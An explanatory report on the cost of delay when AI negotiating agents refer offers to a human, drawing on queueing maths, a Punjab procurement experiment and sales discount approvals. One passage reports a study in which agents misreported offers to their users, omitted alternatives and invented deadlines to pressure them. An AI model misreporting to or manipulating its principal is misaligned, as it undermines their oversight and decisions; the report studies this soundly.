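# Deals Lost to Delay When AI Negotiators Must Consult a Human

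## How referral works and what the wait can cost

People and firms increasingly use software agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them. These agents are built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The person or organisation that an agent negotiates for is its principal, whether the agent is a human or a program. Principals usually give an agent a mandate, the set of terms it may accept without asking, and want to see any offer that falls outside it. Sending the principal such an offer for a decision is called referral, or escalation in software engineering. Referral takes time, and the other side's offer may lapse before the principal answers.

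Almost no one has measured how many deals AI agents lose while waiting to consult a human. The closest evidence comes from a few recent trials of AI agents, and from people and older software that faced the same wait in public purchasing, sales, online haggling, job offers, auctions and bargaining experiments. The settings differ a lot, but the sequence of events is much the same in each.

### One offer, step by step

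Suppose a small manufacturer has a software agent look for a used milling machine, with a mandate to pay up to $40,000. At 10:00 a dealer offers one for $41,500 and promises to hold it until 16:00. The price exceeds the mandate, so the agent refers the offer to the purchasing manager. She is in a meeting and sees the message at 11:30. She asks the workshop whether the machine would fit and decides to accept at 12:10, and the agent tells the dealer a minute later. The reply time, which runs from the start of the referral until the principal's answer reaches the other side, is a little over two hours. The offer life, which is the time before an offer expires, the other side withdraws it or a rival takes it, is six hours, so the manufacturer gets the machine.

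If another buyer had taken the machine at eleven, the acceptance would have come too late. The manufacturer's loss would have been the difference between $41,500 and its reservation price, the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. If its reservation price was $43,000, the manufacturer would have lost $1,500 and had to search again. If the dealer had a second machine or made a similar offer the next day, the manufacturer would have lost only a day and perhaps paid a slightly higher price. The negotiation ends in impasse, meaning without agreement, only if nothing replaces the lapsed offer.

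Delay can cause losses only on offers between the agent's mandate and the firm's reservation price. The firm could close that gap by letting the agent pay up to $43,000 without consulting anyone. But the agent might then pay $43,000 when a lower price would have been enough, and a machine can be a bad purchase for reasons other than price.

The sequence looks much the same in software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, defines escalation as an asynchronous interruption. The system registers the request as pending, notifies a person or a more highly authorised agent, and suspends the first agent until an answer arrives. A human buyer waiting for her manager can keep the dealer talking or ask him to hold the price until Monday, but a suspended agent can do neither unless its designers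 leave part of it running.

The trigger for referral varies between systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of referral mechanisms, describes systems in which the user writes rules about which actions to allow, deny or ask about, and others in which the agent asks when its confidence falls below a threshold. The trigger determines what share of offers have to wait. The extreme case is what INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* calls semi-automation, in which the agent closes a deal only after a final consultation with a human negotiator. Every deal the agent wants to make could then be lost during the wait. The article argues that giving a human the last word may still be worthwhile because it may stop counterparties from exploiting the agent's rules and weaknesses, "though at the cost of efficiency".

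Some of the systems in the survey let the user attach comments or changes to an approval. In a negotiation, a change amounts to a counter-offer, and the dealer's response may require another referral and another wait.

Knowing where the reply time goes helps a firm shorten it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that evaluators of agents that depend on human approval record how long approvals take and how often the human edits or rejects a proposal. For agents that run more freely and hand over to a human only at certain points, it adds the time until the human acknowledges the request, the time until the human is competently in control, and what the agent does in between. In the milling machine example, the manager took ninety minutes to see the message and another forty to decide. An alert on her phone would have shortened only the first part. A firm that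 wants to know what its referrals cost must also record when offers lapsed, which is harder because the other side often doesn't announce it.

The delay caused by consulting a human also matters to a debate about how to build advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that there is no compelling practical reason to develop general-purpose agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. He proposed that a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could supply the same abilities while people chose among the options the services offered. One objection is that a negotiator who stops to consult will lose the deal to a rival who does not. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues more broadly that efficiency will push firms to take humans out of the loop, and that a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategic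 advice has no reason to stay in it. Drexler grants that speed favours direct AI control in tactical tasks such as financial trading and missile guidance. He expects people to keep control of strategy, because the stakes are higher and the urgency lower, and because a strategy approved in advance can still allow very fast responses. Most negotiation lies between these two levels. A mandate is a small strategy approved in advance, so for negotiators the dispute depends largely on how many offers fall outside the mandate and how long those offers stay open.

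### The chance that an offer survives

An offer's survival probability, S, is the chance that it is still open when the principal's answer arrives, or equivalently that the offer life exceeds the reply time. Calculating S requires knowing how both times vary.

The easiest assumption is that both follow an exponential distribution. An open offer then has the same chance of lapsing in the next minute however long it has already been open, and a pending referral has the same chance of an answer in the next minute however long it has been waiting. Let offers last 8 hours on average and replies take 2. Lapses then occur at a rate of 1/8 per hour and answers at a rate of 1/2 per hour. Answers come four times as fast, so the answer arrives first in four cases out of five:

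S = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8

One in five referred offers lapses. If the agent refers 10% of the offers it receives, 2% of all offers lapse during referral. A semi-automated agent that referred every offer would lose 20% at the same speeds. Halving the reply time to one hour raises S, the share of referred offers that survive, to 0.89 and cuts the loss from 2% of all offers to 1.1%. Referring half as many offers instead would have about the same effect.

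Many offers carry a fixed deadline instead. If replies still follow the exponential pattern with an average of 2 hours, the share that arrives after a deadline of d hours is e^(−d/2). About 61% of replies miss a one-hour deadline, 37% miss a two-hour deadline, just under 2% miss an eight-hour deadline and about six in a million miss a 24-hour deadline. An offer that is open for exactly 8 hours therefore lapses in about 2% of referrals, but offers that are open for 8 hours on average lapse in 20%, because some of them vanish within minutes. The average offer life alone is not enough to predict how many offers will lapse. Because the share of late replies rises steeply as deadlines shorten, the other side can put pressure on the recipient with an exploding offer, one with a deadline so short that the recipient cannot compare alternatives.

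Average reply times can mislead in the same way. A principal who answers nine requests out of ten after half an hour, and the tenth after 15.5 hours, also has an average of 2 hours. She misses 10% of deadlines, whether they are one hour or twelve hours long. The exponential formula predicts that she would miss 61% of one-hour deadlines and 0.25% of twelve-hour deadlines.

Her pattern is probably more realistic, since people sleep and go home. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) found that e-mail users replied much more slowly to messages that arrived at night or at the weekend. The study covers ordinary correspondence, and a principal with money at stake may well reply faster, but a referral often lands in the same inbox. When an offer arrives at six in the evening, nobody may look at it before nine the next morning. If offers last 8 hours on average, 15% of such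 offers are still open at nine, and adding the usual 2-hour average wait brings S down to 0.12. Practically no offers that arrive on a Friday evening last until Monday. These figures assume that the other side trades through the night. If both firms keep office hours, offers don't expire overnight and S returns to about 0.8. A firm that keeps office hours therefore loses the most deals when it bargains with software that runs all night.

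Queues do similar damage when one person has to answer for many agents. In the simplest textbook queue, requests arrive at random and one person handles them in order. If she needs six minutes for each on average, the average time from request to answer is twelve minutes at five requests an hour, one hour at nine, and two hours at nine and a half. At ten, the queue grows without limit. A principal with a 2-hour reply time may therefore spend only six minutes thinking about each offer, and in that case a slight cut in the number of referrals would do more for S than any effort to decide faster. Real referrals also tend to arrive in bursts. When market prices jump, many offers fall outside the mandate in the same hour, which is also when rivals are quickest to accept the available offers. The formula treats reply time and offer life as independent, but in such an hour replies take longer and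 offers last for less time.

How much harm a delay does depends on the trade, and agents that bargain against a deadline can wait less than others. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with twenty case studies, found that 66% of the agents in its survey were allowed minutes or longer to respond and that a further 17% had no explicit limit. Fifteen of the twenty cases could run asynchronously, and some collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight. These figures describe how long people will wait for the agent, not how long the agent waits for people, and they come mostly from background work such as preparing insurance approvals, where no rival is bidding. They suggest that builders have so far put many agents where a delay of minutes does little harm.

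### Lost deals and lost value

The harm from referral is the delay loss, which is the value lost when offers that the principal would have accepted lapse during the wait. A count of lapsed offers is a poor measure of this harm, because the principal would have refused some of them anyway. The opposing effect is the deliberation gain, which is the value gained when the principal refuses bad offers or improves terms that the agent would have accepted.

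Suppose an agent receives an offer that is worth +10 to the principal with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the agent cannot tell which. If the agent accepts it, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the agent refers it, the principal learns what it is worth and accepts it only if it is good and still open, so the expected value is 7S. Referral is better when 7S exceeds 1, or when S exceeds about 0.14. The principal could therefore lose more than four-fifths of her referred offers to delay and still do better than if the agent accepted them all.

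Now suppose the offer is good with probability 0.95 and bad with probability 0.05. Accepting it without consulting the human yields 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and referring it yields 9.5S, so referral is better only when S exceeds 0.895. At the S of 0.8 from the earlier example, it is better to accept this offer without referral, whereas it was better to refer the earlier one.

| | Good with probability 0.7 | Good with probability 0.95 |
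|---|---|---|
| Value if accepted unseen | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Deliberation gain | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Delay loss at S = 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Value if referred at S = 0.8 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| S above which referral pays | 0.14 | 0.895 |

In both columns 20% of referred offers lapse, so a firm that tracked only lapses would see no difference between them. The number of good deals lost per hundred referrals is also similar, at 14 for the riskier offer and 19 for the safer one. The two cases differ mainly in how much harm there is for the principal to catch. The break-even value of S is 1 minus the ratio of the expected loss that a referral avoids to the expected gain that it puts at risk. This gives 1 − 6/7 for the riskier offer and 1 − 1/9.5 for the safer one.

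The comparison is between accepting an offer and referring it, so it can guide a principal deciding how wide a mandate to give. Once the mandate is set, an agent with an offer outside it can only refer or refuse. If the agent gains nothing by refusing and loses nothing by asking, referral is never the worse choice, however low S is.

Both of those conditions are assumptions, and so is a third, that the principal learns the true value of the offer. Refusal is worth 0 only if no other deal is available and refusing causes no harm. If the principal could fall back on another deal worth 3, losing the offer would matter less, and the break-even S for the safer offer would drop from 0.895 to about 0.83. If going without the machine would stop production, refusal would be worth less than 0 and the break-even S would rise. If asking takes up time that the principal values at 1, referring the safer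 offer can at best break even, and only if the answer is instant.

The most doubtful assumption is that the principal learns the truth. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes from earlier research that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agent permissions, describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions in which an agent overreached at the time. The experiment covered permissions for software actions, not prices, but missed errors would also matter for offers. If a principal catches only half of the bad offers, the break-even S rises from 0.14 to 0.25 for the riskier offer and from 0.895 to 0.94 for the safer one. If she approves everything,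 referral only adds delay to the agent's own judgement. Long queues make this worse because they lower S and leave less attention for each offer.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for estimating how large the deliberation gain might be with AI agents. In its experiment, language-model agents played seven bargaining games, including the sale of a bicycle and the division of $100. In one version, the agent had its user's preferences in its instructions and acted alone. In the other, it had to learn them from a user, played by a second model, whom it could consult during the talks and who had to approve any final deal. Across 11,200 runs with eight models, the side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The games had a cap on the number of turns but no time limit, so a user's slow answer could not cause an offer to expire.

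The average gain of 13.7% does not account for delay. If each deal had to survive one wait, and a lapsed offer was worth nothing, that gain would disappear once S fell to 0.88. In a simple haggle over the price of one good, the gain was 35.8%, which would disappear only once S fell to 0.74. In two games where the players divided several kinds of goods, there was no significant gain, so a wait would only have lowered returns.

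Pan and colleagues also ran a version in which the user spoke freely at the start, then answered every later question with a stock phrase that left the matter to the agent. About half of the gain, 7.0%, remained. I think this is the experiment's most useful number for anyone worried about delay, because an opening conversation takes place before there is any offer to lose.

 

Compared with that arrangement, further consultation during the talks adds about 6% and is worthwhile only if S stays above 0.94. These are rough figures from simulated users with clear-cut preferences. An agent that picks its questions well would need to wait less often.

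The same runs give more reason to doubt what the principal learns from a referral. In 13% of the runs with a user, according to the model that judged the transcripts, the agent misreported the state of the talks to its user or left out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for one model to 46% for another. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. In 2.5% of runs, the agent pressed its user with unfounded urgency. One said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A principal who relies on the agent to learn the deadline may hurry unnecessarily and lose part of the deliberation gain without avoiding any delay loss.

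### Why records of slow and fast deals mislead

A firm with a log of past negotiations might instead compare the deals that moved quickly with those that moved slowly. It would very likely find that slow deals fail more often, but much of that difference would have nothing to do with the wait.

A buyer who is half inclined to walk away from a weak deal answers late, asks for another quotation and wants time to think it over. The talks are slow because they are failing, and a faster answer from the principal would not have saved them.

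Referred offers are also unusual, since ordinary ones fall inside the agent's mandate. Suppose an agent handles 900 ordinary offers alone and 60% become deals, while it refers 100 unusual ones and 36% become deals, a gap of 24 percentage points. If only 40% of the unusual offers would have become deals with an instant answer, and S is 0.9, then delay accounts for 4 of those points and the difference in the type of offer accounts for the other 20.

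A log of only completed deals is biased in the other direction because it leaves out the longest waits. With the exponential times used above, the average reply time is 2 hours over all referrals, but 1.6 hours for offers that survived and 3.6 hours for those that lapsed. Principals can also hide the effect of delay by replying faster when they know an offer is about to expire. They then reply quickly to short-lived offers, many of which lapse anyway, and slowly to offers that were never in danger.

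To isolate the effect of delay, a study has to hold the offers fixed and vary only the wait. Pan and colleagues held the games and preferences fixed, but they varied whether the user was present and left time out. Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent is a rule change that widens the mandate of some agents but not others, provided those agents are chosen by chance or by something else unrelated to the offers.

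## Purchase approvals in the public offices of Punjab, Pakistan

In 2015 the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, let some purchasing officers, chosen by lottery, spend part of their budgets without prior approval and kept the others under the old rules. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) designed the experiment with the government and describe it in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. Officers who needed less approval paid about 9% less for the same goods. Unlike an AI negotiator's referral to a human, the wait for approval comes after the deal, when the supplier has delivered the goods and wants to be paid.

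### Who buys and who approves

Each government office has one procurement officer with legal authority over small and medium-sized purchases. When a teacher asks for pens, the officer collects quotations, usually three, and must choose the cheapest. The supplier delivers the pens, and the officer checks them and sends the paperwork to the district branch of the Accountant General's office, an independent federal agency. If its auditors find that the officer followed the rules, they issue a cheque for the supplier. If not, they ask for more documents, and the supplier waits longer to be paid.

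The provincial government is the principal and the officer is its agent. The auditors are a third party. They are supposed to protect the government's money, but they may also want a light workload or a bribe, and they have power over the officer because they can withhold approval. Officers take that power seriously. When researchers asked officers what could harm their careers, they named incomplete paperwork as a severe problem much more often than overpaying.

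Auditors have more power near the end of the fiscal year in June, when offices lose any money they have not spent. An officer with unpaid bills then badly needs approval, so an auditor who wants a favour does best to wait until June. An auditor who is merely slow produces the same pattern, because June is the last chance to clear the backlog. In the control group, an average of 39% of approvals came in June, compared with 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Some of that rush comes from officers who submit their bills late, but even among districts with similar shares of late bills, the share that auditors approved in June varied a lot.

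### How the experiment worked

In June 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices in 26 districts to four groups. The offices worked in higher education, health, agriculture, and communications and public works. Of the 688 offices, 587 took part, with about 600 officers. One group kept the old rules, one received more autonomy, one received performance pay, and one received both.

Officers with autonomy had a cash balance of 100,000 rupees (about $1,000, or a tenth of the average budget) from which they could pay suppliers at once. Auditors could no longer delay this spending, though they could still examine it after the end of the year. The finance department also sent officers a list of the documents that auditors could lawfully demand for all other purchases, and told the auditors to keep to it. The cash widened the officer's mandate, and the list limited what the approver could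 ask for outside it. The researchers also tried to have budgets released earlier in the year, because officers ranked late budgets among the main causes of poor value, but this proved impossible.

For the performance pay, a committee ranked officers by the value for money they achieved. The top 7.5% received two months' salary, the next 22.5% one month's and the next 45% half a month's. The bonuses began in the first year and the extra autonomy in the second (July 2015 to June 2016), so the main comparison uses the second year's purchases.

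A lower price can reflect lower quality, so officers entered details of each purchase, such as brand, size and material, in an online system. The researchers visited offices at random to check the entries and found no false descriptions. They limited the analysis to the 25 goods that offices bought most often, which gave 11,771 purchases in the second year. They used the control group's purchases to estimate how much each attribute added to the price, which let them predict what any item would have cost under the old rules. Actual prices varied widely around these predictions. For a pen with a predicted price of 25 rupees, offices paid between 3.50 and 115 rupees.

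| Group | Offices | Price relative to control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 148 | −8% | −14% to −2% |
| Performance pay | 150 | −3% | −8% to +3% |
| Both | 153 | −8% | −14% to −2% |

The table's estimates adjust for every recorded attribute, and the intervals are calculated from their standard errors. The estimates are differences in the logarithm of price. Bandiera and colleagues round the first to 9%, but an exact conversion gives 8%. Other ways of adjusting for quality barely change the autonomy estimate, but the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance ranges from about 2% to 5%, depending on the method. The difference between the effects of autonomy and performance pay is not statistically significant at the 5% level, so pay may have worked almost as well. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a plain-language summary of the experiment, reports a saving of $1.45 for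 every $1 of bonuses, but that saving may be zero because the effect of pay on prices may be zero.

The lower prices don't seem to reflect lower quality. Only one of nine tests for a change in the type of goods showed a clear shift, which was towards more expensive varieties in the group with both treatments. Two findings count against the possibility that auditors put more pressure on the control group to make up for what they could no longer get from the others. Each treatment group usually made up no more than a fifth of the accounts an auditor handled, and control-group prices did not rise faster where more of the neighbouring offices had autonomy.

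### Auditors who held bills until June

To test whether delay was responsible, the researchers classified districts by the share of purchases that auditors had approved in June, at the end of the first year, before any officer had extra autonomy. Where that share was below 22%, autonomy had no detectable effect on prices. Above 22%, it cut prices by about 13% on average, and by up to 20% under the auditors who left the most approvals until June. Performance pay, by contrast, lowered prices where auditors approved bills throughout the year, by 6% in the paper's summary and about 11% in a simpler comparison. It had no effect where the June share was above 48%.

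Records of waiting times fit this account. Autonomy made very long waits for approval rarer, but only in districts with a high June share. In those districts, purchases from July and August became less likely to wait until the following June. Where auditors were prompt, only the shorter delays fell.

The evidence for this split is weaker than for the overall effect. The researchers did not plan the comparison before the experiment, and they could not assign auditors to districts at random, so slow districts may differ in other ways. They also set the cutoffs of 22% and 48% where the differences became statistically significant, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

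By three other measures of auditors' behavior, autonomy still saved more under worse auditors, though the link was sometimes weak. It was weakest for a district's average delay and stronger for the extra time bills waited when the end of the year was far off, which suggests that deliberate hold-ups matter more than general slowness. The effect of performance pay showed no clear relation to any of the three measures, so the claim that bonuses work only under prompt auditors rests on the original measure alone.

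### Why slow payment raises prices

A supplier who must wait six months to be paid for paper is in effect lending to the government, and will probably charge more for the paper as a result. Officers who can pay in cash avoid that extra charge.

This cannot be the whole explanation. An average office has a budget of about a million rupees, so a price cut of 8.5% saves 85,000. If the whole saving came from paying 100,000 rupees in cash, suppliers would have had to add 85% to the price for a wait of six months. That amounts to interest of 242% a year (1.85 × 1.85 ≈ 3.42), which is far above market rates, as Bandiera and colleagues point out. The calculation overstates the interest rate needed because it ignores any time that the list of documents saved on the rest of the budget, but other causes could still account for much of the saving.

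One of those causes is the choice of supplier. In a survey at the end of the experiment, officers with autonomy cared less about whether a supplier sold on credit or could help get a bill past the auditors. An officer who needs such help has fewer suppliers to choose from, and they may not be the cheapest.

Officers with autonomy spent 16% more time on procurement than the control group, and those with performance pay spent 14% more. Officers with autonomy, whether or not they also received performance pay, spent less time negotiating with auditors and instructing their own staff. Autonomy increased procurement time where auditors were slow, and performance pay increased it where auditors were prompt. Each also appeared to lower prices under those same conditions. By a rough calculation, the extra time accounts for 62% of autonomy's effect on prices under slow auditors and 72% of performance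 pay's effect under prompt ones. Bandiera and colleagues caution that these figures include the effects of everything else officers changed when they spent more time on buying. For example, an officer who spends longer looking for a cheaper supplier may also haggle harder, and either could lower the price.

The extra effort suggests that requiring approval has a drawback largely unrelated to how long any single bill waits. If the auditors largely determine what an office pays, the officer gains little from looking for a better price. A buyer who expects a manager to rewrite or stall every deal may likewise stop trying to get good ones.

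### Lost value without lost deals

The experiment found no clear change in how much offices bought or when they bought it, and officers used no more or less of their budgets. Under the old rules, offices still got their pens and paper but paid more for them. Delay loss counts only offers that lapse, so it would be close to zero here.

Higher prices caused by an approval process can do as much harm as lost deals. Suppose an office could pay 100 rupees for goods worth 120 to it, but the approval process raises the price to 109. Its gain falls from 20 rupees to 11, a loss of 45%. It would lose just as much if the price stayed at 100 but 45% of its purchases fell through and were not replaced. A log of completed and failed purchases would show the failures but not the higher prices.

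It would also miss suppliers who never quoted because they refuse to wait for payment. These are lost deals of a sort, although no offer lapsed.

The survival probability S is calculated as if the terms of an offer were fixed. In Punjab, suppliers deal with the same offices year after year and can allow for the wait in their prices. A seller negotiating with an AI agent might do the same after learning that every deal needs a human signature, either by quoting a higher price from the start or by keeping its best terms for buyers who can commit at once. The experiment doesn't show that this happens with AI agents, but the possibility is a reason to compare prices as well as count lapsed offers.

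Autonomy shortened the wait, reduced the paperwork and weakened the auditors' control over the officers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of delay. The 9% is the combined benefit of these changes minus any good that the auditors' checks had done.

### When approval protects the buyer

Whether an approver saves or wastes money depends on what the approver and the agent each want. Bandiera and colleagues model this with two types of officer (the agent) and two types of auditor (the approver). Aligned types act in the public's interest, while misaligned types take bribes or avoid effort, both of which raise the price. They illustrate the model with the following prices for a good that costs at least 100.

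| | No approval needed | Aligned auditor | Misaligned auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Misaligned officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

An aligned auditor lowers a misaligned officer's price from 123 to 113, while a misaligned auditor raises it to 138 because two people now want to gain from the same purchase. A misaligned auditor raises an aligned officer's price by an even larger amount. If half of the officers are misaligned, the average price without approval is 111.5. With approval, it is 106.5 when all auditors are aligned and 136.5 when none are, so approval lowers prices only if fewer than one auditor in six is misaligned. Even if every officer were misaligned, approval would raise prices once more than 40% of auditors were too.

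The same prices show why bonuses might do little under a misaligned auditor. If performance pay turns a misaligned officer into an aligned one, the price falls by 13 under an aligned auditor but only by 3 under a misaligned one.

These prices are invented, so the break-even points of one in six and 40% are only illustrations. More generally, the model's assumptions imply that adding an approval step never lowers the average price if officers and auditors are equally likely to be misaligned. Approvers must be clearly less likely to be misaligned than the people they check, which is a strong assumption when both come from the same offices and face the same temptations.

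The Punjab data give little support to the idea that approval prevents occasional scandals, even if it makes ordinary purchases more expensive. If autonomy had let a few officers pay outrageous prices, the upper end of the price range would have risen, but it seems to have fallen. However, the experiment covered standard goods whose price and quality are easy to check, and it ran for only a year after autonomy began. A permanent change might attract officers who want to misuse the freedom.

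Studies of larger contracts show that giving officials more freedom can do harm. Many countries require an open auction above a certain contract value and let officials choose suppliers more freely below it. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) found that when Hungary introduced such a rule, the extra discretion raised prices and led officials to select less productive contractors. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2021) studied an Italian reform that gave officials more discretion over municipal works. After the reform, politically connected firms won a larger share of the contracts, and the winning firms were less productive than earlier winners.

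Another Italian study was more favourable to discretion. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared public works on either side of a threshold below which officials could more easily limit who was invited to bid. Below the threshold, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the outcomes of the works were no worse and may have been better. A firm may win repeatedly because it is friendly with the official or because its earlier work was good.

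The two Italian results are easier to reconcile if the quality of the buying office matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2018) found that the harm was concentrated among the weaker agencies. They suggest requiring competence and integrity from officials who are given more discretion in *Public procurement*, a VoxEU column on the same research. A country's income is a less reliable guide to the effects of discretion. Bandiera and colleagues cite cross-country work by Bosio and others in which strict procurement laws help in most low-income countries and do harm in richer ones, but looser control lowered prices in Punjab, which is far from rich.

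These threshold studies vary how officials choose a supplier, so they are better evidence of what controls can prevent, and hence of the deliberation gain, than of the effects of delay. None of them measures the losses from waiting for an answer. They do show a weakness that any mandate with a price limit may share. Szucs found that Hungarian officials set the anticipated value of contracts just below the threshold to avoid auctions. An agent that may spend $40,000 without asking could likewise split a $41,500 purchase into two invoices, and the principal would never see the offer that the limit was meant to send them for approval.

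A principal who answers her own agent's referrals may be slow or careless, but she has no reason to hold up a good deal in the hope of a bribe, so the problem of the misaligned auditor does not arise. A milder form of the problem can arise when a firm delegates the decision, for instance to a sales manager who approves discounts or a buyer who must sign off on what a chatbot has agreed with a supplier. Either employee may delay a good deal to avoid blame or extra work, while the firm bears the loss.

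## Discount approvals in company sales

Many companies let their salespeople give discounts up to a limit and require a manager's approval for anything larger. The company is the principal, the salesperson is its agent, and the limit is the agent's mandate. An AI negotiator would make the same kind of referral to a human. The customer waits for an answer before the deal is made and can still buy elsewhere, unlike the suppliers in Punjab, who waited for payment after the deal. However, most of the research compares wide limits with narrow ones and does not measure how long customers wait.

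### How waits add up across tiers

*Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) describes how makers of industrial equipment handle discount approvals. A salesperson may take a set percentage, such as 10%, off the list price and must ask the supervising manager to approve a larger discount. Managers set each salesperson's limit individually and can change it over time, while list prices are usually the same everywhere and rarely change.

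Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin write in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* that price lists with limited discretion for salespeople are the most common approach in many business-to-business markets. Practice varies even within one trade. They cite a 1977 survey of medical supply wholesalers by Stephenson, Cron and Frazier, in which 48% of firms limited salespeople's discretion over prices, 29% had fixed prices and 23% let salespeople charge what they liked.

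Larger companies often have several tiers of approval. A bigger discount goes to a more senior manager and then to the finance department, which checks the profit margin. Lawyers also review the deal if the customer wants unusual contract terms.

Suppose a customer offers $150,000, paid over two years, for a packaging machine listed at $200,000. Accepting the offer requires four approvals, one after the other. Such offers stay open for 80 working hours (two weeks) on average, and all times follow the exponential pattern from the first section.

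| Step | Average wait in working hours | Chance that the offer survives the step |
|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | 4 | 95% |
| Regional director | 8 | 91% |
| Finance | 8 | 91% |
| Legal | 12 | 87% |
| All four | 32 | 68% |

The chances of surviving each step multiply, so the company loses almost a third of these offers even though no single step loses more than 13%. If finance and legal worked on the request at the same time, 72% would survive. If the last step sends back a quarter of requests with a question and they have to go through the whole chain again, the average wait rises from 32 hours to about 43.

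Much of the wait may be time in a queue like the one in the first section. A finance analyst who needs half an hour for each request and receives fifteen in an eight-hour day would take eight hours to reply on average. If salespeople could approve slightly larger discounts themselves, and requests fell to twelve a day as a result, the average reply would take two hours.

A large share of deals can need approval. Gangadhar's *Effectiveness of Price Delegation* quotes a management handbook by Crainer and Dearlove (2004) that describes more than 80% of cases as exceptions requiring talks between marketing and sales.

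Whether a wait of four working days matters depends on the product. A car buyer sitting in a dealer's office may leave within the hour. Lo and colleagues report that selling industrial equipment can take months, because the salesperson has to learn what the customer needs and adapt the machine to it. A customer who has already spent months is unlikely to leave over a few more days, unless a rival's quotation is about to expire.

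### What the seller knows and why the price may be too low

The salesperson often knows how eager the customer is and what rivals have offered, and the approver can learn this only from the salesperson. The approver probably knows more about costs and where the market is heading.

The salesperson also has a reason to use this knowledge in ways that reduce the company's profit. Commissions in industrial equipment usually depend on revenue, which managers told Lo and colleagues is easier to observe and harder to manipulate than profit. But a salesperson who earns a share of revenue loses little by cutting the price. If a machine with a list price of $100,000 costs $80,000 to make, a 5% discount cuts the commission on a sale by 5% but the company's margin by 25%. If the machine has a 50% chance of selling at list price, the salesperson gains when the discount raises that chance above 53%, but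 the company gains only when it rises above 67%.

About 72% of executives in a survey agreed that salespeople want to charge prices that are too low, according to MIT News. The survey was part of the research for a 2014 paper by Simester and Zhang. *Why Do Salespeople Spend So Much Time Lobbying for Low Prices?* examines why companies tolerate salespeople spending so much time asking for discounts. Simester's explanation is that a difficult process can benefit the company, because salespeople then go through it only when they need to, and the company can trust their requests more.

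In the example above, suppose the seller earns a 3% commission. A discount that raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 60% adds $210 to the seller's expected commission but lowers the company's expected profit. A discount that raises the chance to 90% adds $1,065 and also benefits the company. If each request takes time that the seller values at $400, the seller will ask for the second discount but not the first. $400 is the exact value at which the seller asks for a discount only when the company would gain from it.

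This argument justifies making requests laborious for the seller, but not keeping the customer waiting. A company could demand a detailed written case for each discount and still answer within the hour. The argument also depends on the seller disliking the work. A software agent can easily write a hundred detailed requests, so a company that replaced its salespeople with agents would have to discourage weak requests in some other way, perhaps by limiting each agent's requests per month.

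Managers can also check discounts after the sale. The managers Lo and colleagues interviewed look for salespeople who repeatedly discount close to their limit, and suggest how those salespeople could have handled the sales better. Customers don't have to wait for this check, but it comes too late to stop a bad deal, so it suits companies that make many small mistakes better than companies that a single mistake could ruin.

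### How wide the limit should be

Lo and colleagues model the seller's knowledge and temptation together. The customer values the machine at some amount between a minimum and the list price, with every amount equally likely. With probability q, the seller learns this value and charges exactly that amount. Otherwise, the seller knows no more than the company does and prefers the price with the highest expected revenue, while the company prefers the one with the highest expected profit.

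Suppose values range from $40,000 to $100,000 and the machine costs $30,000 to make. A seller who hasn't learned the value would charge $50,000, while the company would want $65,000. If q is 0.2, the company's expected profit per customer, before paying the seller, is as follows.

| Seller's authority | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| None (fixed price of $65,000) | $20,400 |
| Any price | $21,300 |
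| Any price from $61,100 up | $22,700 |
| The same, with instant approval of justified lower prices | $24,100 |

A limited mandate does better than full pricing discretion or none because it lets an informed seller adjust the price while limiting how far an uninformed one can cut it. The more often the seller learns what the customer is willing to pay, the lower the minimum price should be.

The last row adds an approval step to the original model, in which the company loses any customer who will not pay the minimum. This assumes that the approver can tell when the seller really knows the customer's value. About 7% of customers would then need approval. If approval took long enough to reduce S to 68%, as in the packaging machine example, the company would lose about two deals per hundred customers. Its expected profit would fall from $24,100 to $23,700, which is still more than it would earn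 without an approval step. Profit would fall by only 2% because these customers pay the lowest prices and so yield the smallest margins.

To test the model, Lo and colleagues surveyed sales managers at equipment makers with annual sales above $100 million. They received usable answers from 261 firms, 30% of those surveyed, and each firm answered about one salesperson. Salespeople with longer tenure or higher skill ratings had more authority over prices, as the model predicts. So did those on higher commissions, who have more reason to find out what a customer will pay. A commission rate one percentage point higher was associated with a maximum discount 2.9 percentage points larger, or roughly $50,000 on the average salesperson's annual sales of $1.7 million. Each extra year of tenure was associated with a maximum discount about half a percentage point larger.

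These figures show how companies set discount limits, but not whether the limits are right. They also make it harder to interpret surveys that compare the performance of companies with wide and narrow limits. If a company lets its best salespeople offer the largest discounts, it may sell more because its salespeople are good, regardless of how much authority they have.

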